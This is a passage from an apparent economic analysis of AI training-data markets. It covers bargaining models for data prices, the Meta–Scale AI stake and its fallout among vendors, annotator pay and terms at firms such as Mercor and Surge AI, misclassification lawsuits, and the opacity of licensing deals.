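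The model shows what happens if original creators leave, but it doesn't prove that they will. The pressure on them depends on the firm paying a uniform price and caring only about immediate profit. As Dai and colleagues recognise, a firm that could pay by type of creator would keep its original ones. Developers can already do some of this by negotiating archive by archive and paying more for scarce credentials. The curse is therefore a bigger risk for text that developers gather in bulk than for work they commission. The proposed remedy, an intermediary that bargains for all the creators, would also need to know who is original.

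### When only the buyer can test the data

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what the data is worth. In practice, a publisher has no obvious way to find out how much its archive would improve a model, whereas a developer can test this by training a small model on a sample. In most markets with hidden quality, such as used cars, the seller knows more than the buyer. In *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (current version dated 23 July 2026), He, Yang and Zhao study the reverse case, where the buyer knows more, and call the result a verification trap.

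If the buyer makes a single final offer, it pays every seller only the cost of preparing and delivering the data. Sellers accept because the offer covers their costs. The buyer does better by offering everyone this price than by offering more for good data, because a higher offer would reveal to the seller that the data was good.

Letting sellers set the price helps them only partly. Suppose half of all datasets are worth 100 to the buyer and half are worth 20, and each seller has a hint about quality that is right 80 percent of the time. A seller with a hint of high quality expects the data to be worth 84 and asks for that, while a seller with a hint of low quality asks for 36. If the data priced at 36 is actually worth 100, the buyer makes a profit of 64. Among 100 sellers there will be about ten of these bargains, and the number grows with the number of sellers. The buyer can find them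 because it tests every dataset.

The buyer's advantage shrinks when sellers are better informed. The buyer's average profit on a good dataset is 25.6 when the hints sellers receive are right 80 percent of the time, and 7.6 when they are right 95 percent of the time. He et al. therefore recommend independent certification of data quality.

They assume that the buyer's tests are perfect, which is doubtful. Fan and colleagues added blocked medical sites back into the data late in training, at two scales. In the 100-billion-token run, the model's score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, fell from 57.4 to 57.0. In the 1.7-trillion-token run, it rose from 61.4 to 63.0. A developer that had tested the sites only at the smaller scale might have concluded that they were worthless. Still, the trap requires only that the developer know more than the publisher, and even a noisy test gives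 the developer some information that a publisher without one lacks.

### Work that is hard to replace

The medical result also shows that the rest of the web doesn't duplicate some publishers' work. In the larger run, adding back the blocked medical sites also raised the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference. News did not help even with questions based on Reuters articles, where the score went from 65.1 to 64.6.

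Rare books seem to be hard to replace too. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested how well GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models could fill in a missing name in passages from 12,916 books. Some of the books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could have used for training. Popular books are more likely to be in Books3, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the study used patterns in the publication years of Books3 titles to isolate the effect of inclusion. Inclusion improved accuracy, especially for less popular books. This is what we would expect from overlap, because a bestseller's characters also appear in reviews, summaries and fan sites, while an obscure novel's may appear only in the novel.

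The size of the effect is in dispute. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique on the legal scholar Matthew Sag's website, attributes the reported gain of 21 to 23 percent to the study's method and its narrow definition of performance. The objection to the definition is strong, because recalling a character's name shows that a model has probably seen the book, but not that the book made the model more useful to anyone.

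Developers mix thousands of sources in their training data, so one archive changes the quality of the whole mixture only slightly. He and colleagues argue that good data becomes far more valuable as developers try to solve a larger share of tasks. In their model, the share an AI system can solve depends on computing power and the quality of its training data. Solving half of all tasks takes 3 units of computing with data of quality 0.5, and 1 unit with data of quality 1. Solving 90 percent takes 99 units against 9, and solving 99 percent takes 9,999 against 99. A developer at the frontier would therefore pay a great deal for the better data. But He and colleagues assume that the developer trains on a single source, so their argument fits a large, specialised collection better than a single author's work.

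Fresh news can be hard to replace at first. In the first hour after an event, only a few reporters may have the facts, so almost nothing else overlaps with their work. By the next day, other outlets have repeated the story, and the first report is easy to replace. Pretraining happens too late to capture that early value, so a publisher would have to sell it through a licence to use articles when a model answers questions. None of these measurements covers that kind of licence.

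An exclusive archive keeps its advantage longer, provided nobody leaks or republishes it. But a developer will pay almost nothing for even an irreplaceable work, such as the only history of a small village, if hardly any users ask about its subject.

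## How owning a data supplier changes the bargain

A developer can make its suppliers easier to replace by securing its own source of data. This raises F, the developer's fallback in the bargaining formula price = s + b(V − F − s). With V at 100, s at 10 and an even split (b = 0.5), a batch of data sells for 45 when F is 20. Suppose the developer sets up a team that could produce data worth 90 at a cost of 20. F rises to 90 − 20 = 70, and the price falls to 20. The price may fall even if the team never produces anything, as long as the supplier believes it could.

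### Staff, users and models as substitutes

Hiring annotators directly is the closest real case to this example, and labs do it as much for secrecy as for price. Brendan Foody, who runs the vendor Mercor, told Reuters in June 2025 that many AI labs wanted in-house labellers to keep their data secure (republished by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). Mercor also builds recruiting technology for labs, so Foody had a reason to promote the idea.

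In 2026 Meta tried using its existing staff to supply data. According to Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026), it drafted engineers in the 6,500-person unit to label data, and its chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta also ran an AI-training programme that collected data from employees, but paused it in June after they objected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026), so the remaining staff were in a poor position to refuse. But in-house work raises F only by what it produces minus what it costs. An engineer labelling data isn't writing software, and may resign over the assignment.

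A developer's users can also stand in for paid suppliers. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a cover letter, rejects the first version and keeps the second has supplied a prompt and a preference without being paid. Google also has users on YouTube, Meta has them on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI belongs to the same group as the social network X. Users don't negotiate a price, but they can opt out, where the service allows it, or stop using it.

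This free data lowers the price of bought data only where the two overlap. Suppose a developer's chat records are worth 30 to it. If a model learns nothing from them that it would also learn from a licensed archive, they add 30 to both V and F, and the archive still sells for 45. If they add only 10 once the developer has the archive, V is 110, F is 50 and the price drops to 35. Everyday conversations probably overlap a good deal with the work of annotators who write ordinary prompts or compare casual replies. They overlap much less with a cardiologist's grading criteria, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. Chat records can even make an expert's work more valuable, because the developer can use them to find the questions its model gets wrong.

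AI feedback puts a ceiling on the price of human ratings. Suppose a model can make 10,000 comparisons for $200, and its mistakes would cost the developer $6,000 in lost quality. The developer will pay people at most $6,200 for the same comparisons, or 62 cents each. In the formula, F has risen to within $6,200 of V. As models get better at judging, the lost quality shrinks and the ceiling falls.

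Annotators help create this price ceiling for themselves or their successors, since a judging model may have learned from earlier annotators' choices. This resembles the data externality between similar users, except that earlier sellers lower the price for later ones. The ceiling is much higher for work where a mistake is expensive, or where only an expert could tell that the model had made one.

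### When a developer buys into its vendor

Owning a stake in one vendor raises F when the developer bargains with the others, because it can send the work elsewhere. The stake also changes the bargain with the vendor it has invested in, since part of any overpayment comes back as profit. Economists who study vertical mergers have identified two reasons such a deal may benefit everyone and one important reason it may not.

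The first benefit comes from removing a middleman's margin. Suppose a developer posts a price to a vendor, which posts a rate to annotators, and both firms have buyer power. With a supply elasticity of 2, the markdown formula implies that each firm pays two thirds of what an hour of annotation is worth to it. If the hour is worth $60 to the developer, the vendor gets $40 and the annotator gets $26.67. If the two firms merge, only one markdown remains and the annotator gets $40.

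| | Developer pays vendor | Annotator earns | Hours bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | $40.00 | $26.67 | 100 |
| Developer owns 49% of the vendor | $47.81 | $31.87 | 143 |
| One merged firm | – | $40.00 | 225 |

The merged firm also earns more. Its profit is $4,500, against $3,333 for the two separate firms combined, because the higher rate attracts more than twice as many hours. A 49 percent stake has about 40 percent of the effect of a full merger. The developer offers the vendor a higher price because it gets back nearly half of the vendor's profit, but the vendor still sets its own rate for annotators.

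All this depends on the vendor having a markdown to remove. If vendors already compete hard for annotators, a merger gains little. Part of the vendor's margin also pays for recruiting people and checking their work, which would still have to be done after a merger. Mercor charges a flat percentage fee, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and a developer that bought the company would save only what remains of that fee after these costs.

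The second benefit is that common ownership protects investment. Suppose a vendor has to spend 40 on recruiting surgeons and building software that only one developer can use. Once it has spent the money, the two sides negotiate as before and the price is 45. That is only 35 more than the vendor's fallback of 10, which doesn't cover the 40 it spent. A vendor that foresees this won't start, although the project would have produced a net gain of 30. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Common ownership solves it, and a contract that pays the vendor in advance can too.

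These benefits must be weighed against the risk of foreclosure. The vendor might refuse to serve its owner's rivals, or serve them badly. This would be profitable only if the owner gained more from its rivals' difficulties than the vendor lost in sales, and those difficulties would be brief if other vendors could take over the work. The developer might also stop buying from independent vendors. If enough of them closed, annotators would have fewer places to work, and the elasticity facing the remaining vendor would fall. In the example, a drop from 2 to 0.5 would cut the merged firm's rate from $40 to $20. Annotators would then be worse off than under two separate firms, even though the merger had removed a middleman.

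### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI, founded in 2016, sold annotation to competing developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. It took in $870 million in 2024, of which Google paid about $150 million, according to Reuters' sources. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49 percent stake for $14.3 billion, which valued the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation.

*Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) reported that Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes. The Decoder (2025) relays a CNBC report that Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, although American antitrust authorities can review deals that don't transfer control. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI effort, and a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow. A Meta spokesperson said the companies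 would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models".

*Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing two people familiar with the deal, that a large portion of the investment committed Scale to future projects for Meta. This advance payment is a remedy for hold-up, since Scale could recruit specialists for Meta without fearing that Meta would later bargain the price down.

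Meta can't have bought its stake in Scale mainly to save the middleman's margin. Garrett Lord, who runs the rival vendor Handshake, estimated in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on human data. If Meta spent all of that at Scale and Scale kept 30 percent as profit, Meta's share of the profit would be $147 million a year, or about 1 percent of what it paid for the stake. Wang's move to Meta presumably accounts for a good part of the price.

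Other customers began to leave within days. Google had planned to spend about $200 million at Scale in 2025, but five sources told Reuters that it intended to cut ties. It held talks with several of Scale's rivals that week. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. This was the reverse of ordinary foreclosure, since the customers chose to leave while Scale wanted to keep them.

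Their reason was secrecy. Customers often give a vendor proprietary data and unreleased prototypes for its annotators to work on, and Google did not want Meta to learn from these what Google was building. Lord compared the situation to a carmaker letting a competitor walk through its factory. Scale replied that it protected customer data as it always had and that smaller competitors were spreading false claims. But *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a post on Scale's own blog explaining why the company doesn't sell to Chinese labs, says that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it".

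Meta's stake doesn't explain every customer's departure from Scale. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing out its work with Scale but said the process had begun before the deal (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI wanted more specialised work than Scale could offer. Yet just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had indicated that the company would keep using Scale. Google had also been spreading its purchases among more vendors for over a year, but it moved to take all its key contracts away from Scale only after Meta bought in, which makes its exit the clearest effect of the deal.

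### Scale after the deal

About a month later Scale laid off roughly 14 percent of its staff, mostly in data labelling. In a memo reported by The American Bazaar, interim chief executive Jason Droege wrote that the company had expanded its generative AI capacity "too quickly" and that he hoped the changes would "win back customers that have slowed down work with us". In September Droege gave a more favourable account, telling Axios that Scale had grown every month since the deal (*Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). He put revenue from the newer business of building AI applications at $200 million to $300 million, but described the data business only as "very, very large".

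Scale has since moved further from its original business. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, as chief executive. By then its applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In early December it cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which serves AI labs. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business and restructuring the team around customers' changing needs.

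*Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale had about 1,300 full-time staff in mid-2026 and a revenue target of more than $1 billion for the year. If it meets the target, Scale will have grown by at least 15 percent in two years despite losing Google. Faisal also lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier team serves, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of 2025 unless some work continued or resumed. *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (新浪财经, 2026), a Chinese financial bulletin from 1 December, lists Meta, the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Defense Department among Scale's clients.

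Meta kept buying from other vendors after it bought into Scale. Ten months later, in April 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) listed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of Mercor, one of Scale's main competitors. Meta paused its work with Mercor because of a security breach there, and a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

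A data vendor can be a security risk even if no rival owns it. A breach at one vendor may have given hackers details of how several developers train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Any vendor that works for several labs holds secrets from all of them, which gives each lab a reason to bring the most sensitive work in-house.

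### Competition for annotators

Scale's rivals reported a rush of business in June 2025. Lord said that demand at Handshake "tripled overnight". Turing's chief executive said it had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by year's end. All three had an interest in making Scale's troubles look large. Mercor's figures are better evidence because they come partly from financial documents. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025.

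The deal probably increased competition among vendors for experts. Several firms suddenly needed historians, programmers and scientists to take over work that Scale had done. An annotator with offers from Mercor and Handshake has a better fallback than one with an offer only from Scale. Some of Scale's employees signed with two rival data firms within a week.

The effect on total demand was smaller than the vendors' revenue suggests. When Google moves a contract from Scale to Turing, it still needs about the same number of hours of work, and the developers buying the work are the same. An annotator who lost a Google project at Scale would have had to find a place on one at another vendor. Revenue figures also include what vendors pay experts, and they don't show how much any one person earned. Settling the question would require comparing the rate for the same task before and after June 2025,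 at Scale and at its rivals.

Mercor would very likely have grown without the Meta deal, though perhaps not as fast. Developers were already looking for people with rarer skills when Meta made its offer, partly because they had begun training models to reason through hard problems step by step. A single annotation by a specialist could cost as much as $100. Handshake was getting requests in subjects such as music theory and English literature, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*.

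Using many vendors gives a developer much of the bargaining power it might seek by owning one. Google could leave Scale quickly because its contracts allowed it and other firms were ready to do the work, so its F was high all along. The vendors are in a weaker position. Makers of AI models supplied 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the top customers it named to potential investors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them left, Mercor would struggle to replace the income, while the customer could go to Turing or Handshake.

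Outsiders know more about what these developers buy than about how much data their own staff produce. Faisal writes that the biggest labs are doing more of their data work in-house, but gives no figures. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8 both describe buying work through vendors or platforms. Mercor's revenue shows that the developers kept spending more on outside work while they had access to their own staff, their users' conversations and AI feedback.

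That is good evidence that these substitutes have not yet replaced experts. It is weak evidence about people who rate everyday chatbot replies, because spending on specialists could grow while the price of ordinary ratings fell. A surgeon who writes grading criteria can go back to operating if the offer is too low, and a developer has few other ways to get the same judgment. Someone who picks the better of two casual replies competes with the developer's users, who do it for free, and with a model that does it for a couple of cents.

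## What annotators are paid and on what terms

Data vendors pay experts far more than general raters. In October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Surge AI was offering startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. At about the same time, Mercor ended a Meta project on which thousands of people tagged videos and ranked chatbot replies for $21 an hour, and offered them similar work for $16 an hour.

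### Advertised rates

The widest comparison of current rates is *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, a job board that reads the platforms' public listings every hour and publishes the median hourly rate each platform advertises. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate, and its medians cover the four weeks up to that date.

For roles open to US residents, the site compared platforms within ten kinds of work. In the typical kind, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24, a ratio of 12.5. The site also compares narrower fields, without limiting them to roles open to Americans:

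| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

A platform's median pay depends on which jobs it is hiring for. The category "Finance and accounting" could include both a merger specialist and a bookkeeper, so part of each gap probably reflects differences in the work.

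Earnings also depend on hours, not just the advertised rate. Someone who accepts a role at $100 an hour and gets four hours of work that month earns $400. Company averages can mislead too. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that Mercor paid $95 an hour on average while rivals like Scale and Surge paid about $30. Yet Surge's best offers that autumn were far above $185, the top of Mercor's advertised range for contract work. The averages may reflect how many experts each company hires more than what it pays each one.

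### From the developer's budget to the worker

Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* gives more detail on the 30 suppliers that SOMO linked to five large technology companies. Google and Microsoft each appear to use 15 of them. The list is based on public sources and is probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Twenty of the suppliers have headquarters in the United States, although people in poorer countries do much of the work.

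Some suppliers, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing companies that employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others, including Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms where a large pool of people take on tasks or projects. Recruiters may add another layer. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn advert from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles. The advert led to Mercor, whose managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

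Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a vendor keeps. Earlier in 2026, the company reported monthly revenue of $83.3 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. It pays contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. Contractors therefore receive about 73 percent of revenue if Mercor pays that much every day of the month, or about 52 percent if it does so only on working days. Mercor keeps the rest, though not all of it is profit. The two figures may also come from different months, which would skew the estimate because the company was growing fast.

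Developers' changing needs explain some pay cuts. Dzieza describes a typical sequence, in which a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and work stops while the developer tests whether the data helped, then returns with slightly different instructions. If the new tasks take longer, the price the vendor quoted no longer covers them, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Vendors accept this risk because only about half a dozen developers buy such data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Silva reports that one client can account for up to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue (Tech Policy Press misreported this as profits).

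Appen's loss of its Google contract shows how much a vendor can depend on one client. In 2023, Appen's American workers on a Google project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. A year later Google ended the contract, which supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and was moving the work to new suppliers. Other vendors could reasonably doubt that they would keep a client after raising pay, though the timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise.

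### What workers report

Surveys measure actual pay better than adverts do, but the available ones are small. Among the 160 American data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

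Unpaid waiting reduces annotators' real hourly pay. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. A respondent with the median pay and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week earns $13.59 per hour at the computer, and one who waits eight earns $11.76.

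A union that wants to organise these workers helped run the survey, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer it, so it can't establish the average pay of American annotators. But it shows that annotation can pay poorly even in the United States, so cheap labour abroad doesn't fully explain low rates.

*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 Latin American annotators between May and August 2025. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 percent had two or more jobs. Women listed low pay and the lack of benefits as their main difficulties, followed by infrequent work. One annotator in Caracas started looking for tasks at 4 a.m. because logging on 15 minutes late could mean finding none left.

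Mushro, affiliated with the data company Sapien AI, recruited partly through WhatsApp and Signal groups, where participants passed the survey on to people they knew. Mushro acknowledges that this favoured people with reliable internet and an interest in discussing their conditions. The percentages also suggest that many people skipped questions. Mushro reports that 68.8 percent of respondents were women, and with 30 people or fewer, only 11 out of 16 gives that figure.

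Reports from Asia and Africa describe similar problems. In 2025 Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum, according to Silva. An investigation of the platform Mindrift in South Africa, cited by Mushro, found many adverts for AI tutors but little work. Neither account gives a typical national wage for this work.

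Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed crowdworkers and found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries, even when workers there did the same tasks for the same client as well as or better than workers in richer countries. Fairwork has assessed four of the suppliers on SOMO's list, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the local minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen says it has since introduced rates that meet local minimums. Scale calls Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas".

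### Why annotators don't simply leave

An annotator's fallback is usually another platform or an ordinary job, and several common terms of annotation work make both harder to get or less attractive.

Projects can stop without notice. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it within the week. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and hundreds of people rushed to claim them. Staying available for these announcements makes it hard to hold a second job with fixed hours. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

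Moving to another platform usually means more unpaid interviews and tests. Suppose an annotator who earns $20 an hour could earn $22 elsewhere, but only after ten unpaid hours of applications and assessments. The annotator would lose $200 in earnings and need 100 hours at the higher rate to recover it. Staying is sensible if the new project might end after two weeks, as a $55-an-hour project did for a Mercor worker described by Futurism. The application may also fail. Katya applied for dozens of roles and got three.

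Secrecy prevents annotators from using their experience to get better pay. One Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their work only in broad terms, such as improving models in some field "for a top AI lab", so they couldn't show another employer what they had made. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power". Annotators who don't know the client also can't easily find out what it pays the vendor.

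Monitoring can lower annotators' pay per hour worked even when the hourly rate stays the same. Mercor used a program called Insightful to record people's working time and computer activity, and the company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris, a television producer, began switching the program off and working unpaid to read instructions and finish difficult tasks, because colleagues who exceeded the target time had disappeared from the project. At $50 an hour, someone who works eight hours on a task but records only three and a half earns about $22 per hour worked.

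Pressure to work faster can also spoil the data. After the target time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, one retail expert turned off the tracker and asked chatbots to help write questions that a model would get wrong. Vendors forbid using chatbots because developers are paying for human work.

Platforms can also remove people without explanation. On Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, workers often learn they have been removed only when they find their task list empty. One former worker found that the support button had stopped working too. The threat of removal discourages people from complaining or asking for more, especially if they have no other income.

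### One project, two rates

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told people working on Musen, a Meta project, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and Mercor had recently told them that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, 24 percent less than they had earned on Musen.

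A contractor who worked on both projects told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Some contractors had wanted to boycott Nova but needed the income. According to Dzieza, Mercor had deleted most of the chat channels and disabled direct messages on the new project, which made it harder for contractors to share information or organise.

Mercor told Business Insider that the outlet's information was "inaccurate" but declined to say how. Its email to workers had said that Nova would offer steadier work and let people work more hours each week. Someone who moved from 20 hours a week at $21 to 30 hours at $16 would earn $480 instead of $420. That trade would be reasonable for some people, but workers were not given the option of keeping the old terms.

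There were other cases like Musen. Another contractor told Business Insider that Mercor had replaced a project with a similar one paying $10 less an hour. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on.

### Contractor status in court

The Nova rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A Mercor supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively hire from those states but would let people already on the project continue. Mercor could offer that rate because it treats its annotators as independent contractors, who aren't entitled to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Contractor status also lets a vendor keep extra people on call at no cost.

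California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of the ABC test. The worker must be free from the company's control, do work outside its usual business, and run an independent business doing that kind of work. The second part is especially hard for a data vendor to prove, since producing data is its usual business.

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payment, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that Scale periodically took screenshots of workers' computers, docked pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

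Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The sum is about 1.4 percent of Scale's revenue in 2024 alone. The settlement does not decide whether annotators are employees, so another vendor can still argue that its annotators are contractors.

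Other vendors face similar claims. Clarkson Law Firm, which published *AI Taskers and Trainers*, filed a suit against Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that it failed to pay workers the minimum wage or to pay them for overtime or training. By March 2026 workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. One alleged that a man had accepted a project without knowing that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing his account if he abandoned it. A further suit, filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The US Department of Labor, by contrast, dropped an investigation into Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day that another former worker sued the company, according to Gazetteer SF.

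### Buyer power and the other explanations

Low pay and harsh terms could reflect buyer power, but also a surplus of willing workers, easy tasks, low local wages or falling demand for simple ratings.

Skill clearly explains much of the gap between a $16 rater and a $400 lawyer, partly because the lawyer can go back to paying clients. But high pay doesn't always depend on having well-paid work elsewhere. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and few poets can earn that by writing poetry. Developers must value their judgment highly, or have trouble finding enough people who can grade a poem.

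Skill is a less certain explanation for the gaps between platforms. A lawyer who could earn $141 an hour at IXO has little reason to accept $20 from RWS. Either the RWS roles are easier, or they attract people who can't get the better job or don't know about it. A researcher could test the skill explanation by having the same qualified people apply to both platforms. If both offered them similar work at such different rates, skill could not explain the gap.

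Across all roles, wherever the platforms hire, the best payer typically offers 3.8 times as much as the worst. The ratio is slightly higher, at 4.35, for roles open to US residents, so location doesn't explain the typical gap in listed rates. It does more to explain the widest gap, which is 25-fold across all roles and half that for roles open to US residents.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Fairwork found that people doing the same work equally well face worse conditions in poorer countries. This suggests that the value of the work doesn't explain the difference, but low local wages still could. One test would be whether pay rises when a second vendor opens in a city that had only one. If it does, while the work and local wages stay the same, the first vendor was probably using its buyer power to keep pay low.

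There is good evidence that more people want this work than can get it. In August 2025, Handshake's job site had over 16 percent fewer postings than a year earlier, and each received 26 percent more applications, Dzieza reports. Mercor's workers competed for tasks and asked for extra hours, which suggests that Mercor paid a higher rate than it needed to. But vendors create part of this surplus of workers themselves, because keeping people waiting costs them nothing.

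Demand for simple work has fallen in places. xAI cut more than 500 labellers in September 2025 as it shifted towards specialists, and Scale cut a team of generalist contractors the following month. Experts can lose work too. A linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week found it harder and harder to write questions that the models couldn't answer, and had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's report appeared.

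The move from Musen to Nova is a useful test because skill and location stayed the same. The remaining explanations predict different changes in total hours and in the price that the developer pays the vendor:

| Why pay fell | Total hours worked | Developer's price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| More people want the work | Rise | Falls |
| The developer has less use for the work | Fall | Falls |
| The vendor uses more buyer power | Fall | Stays the same or rises |
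| The developer uses more buyer power | Fall | Falls |

If Meta still paid Mercor the same hourly rate, Mercor kept the $5. If Meta's rate and the total hours both fell, Meta either valued the work less or was bargaining harder with Mercor. Telling which would require knowing how much the labels improved Meta's models. Mercor's promise of more hours for each person doesn't show that total hours rose, because fewer people may have worked on Nova.

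If a large number of workers accepted the lower rate, that would also show that Mercor could cut pay without losing many of them, though a shortage of other jobs could be the reason. If the elasticity of labor supply were 5, a 24 percent pay cut would leave about a quarter of the hours that people had been willing to work, equivalent to about 1,300 of the original 5,000 people. If it were 0.1, the figure found on Mechanical Turk, the cut would leave 97 percent of the hours, equivalent to nearly 4,900 people. Dzieza reports that thousands joined Nova's chat, but Mercor hasn't published how many stayed or how many hours they worked.

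## What licensing deals reveal about price and bargaining position

Annotators can at least look up what vendors advertise, but publishers negotiating with developers have much less information because most licences are secret. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals and found a price for only 16.

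### Two lists of deals

Jia and colleagues compiled their list of deals from 2016 to 2025 mostly from press releases and news reports. It gives the buyer, the seller, the type of data and any reported payment. News accounts for 26 of the deals, and OpenAI is the buyer in 24. The list records revenue sharing with contributors for only six deals. In two of them, the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata share revenue with news publishers, who may not pass anything on to their journalists. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who keeps his own tracker of licensing deals, said on a podcast that ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money, as far as he knew.

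The known prices add up to $677.3 million, but this total is a poor guide to the size of the market because it combines five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp with only one year of Google's payments to Reddit. The News Corp payments alone make up more than a third of the total. The list also includes four disputes in litigation, including one between OpenAI and The New York Times, who have never signed a licence.

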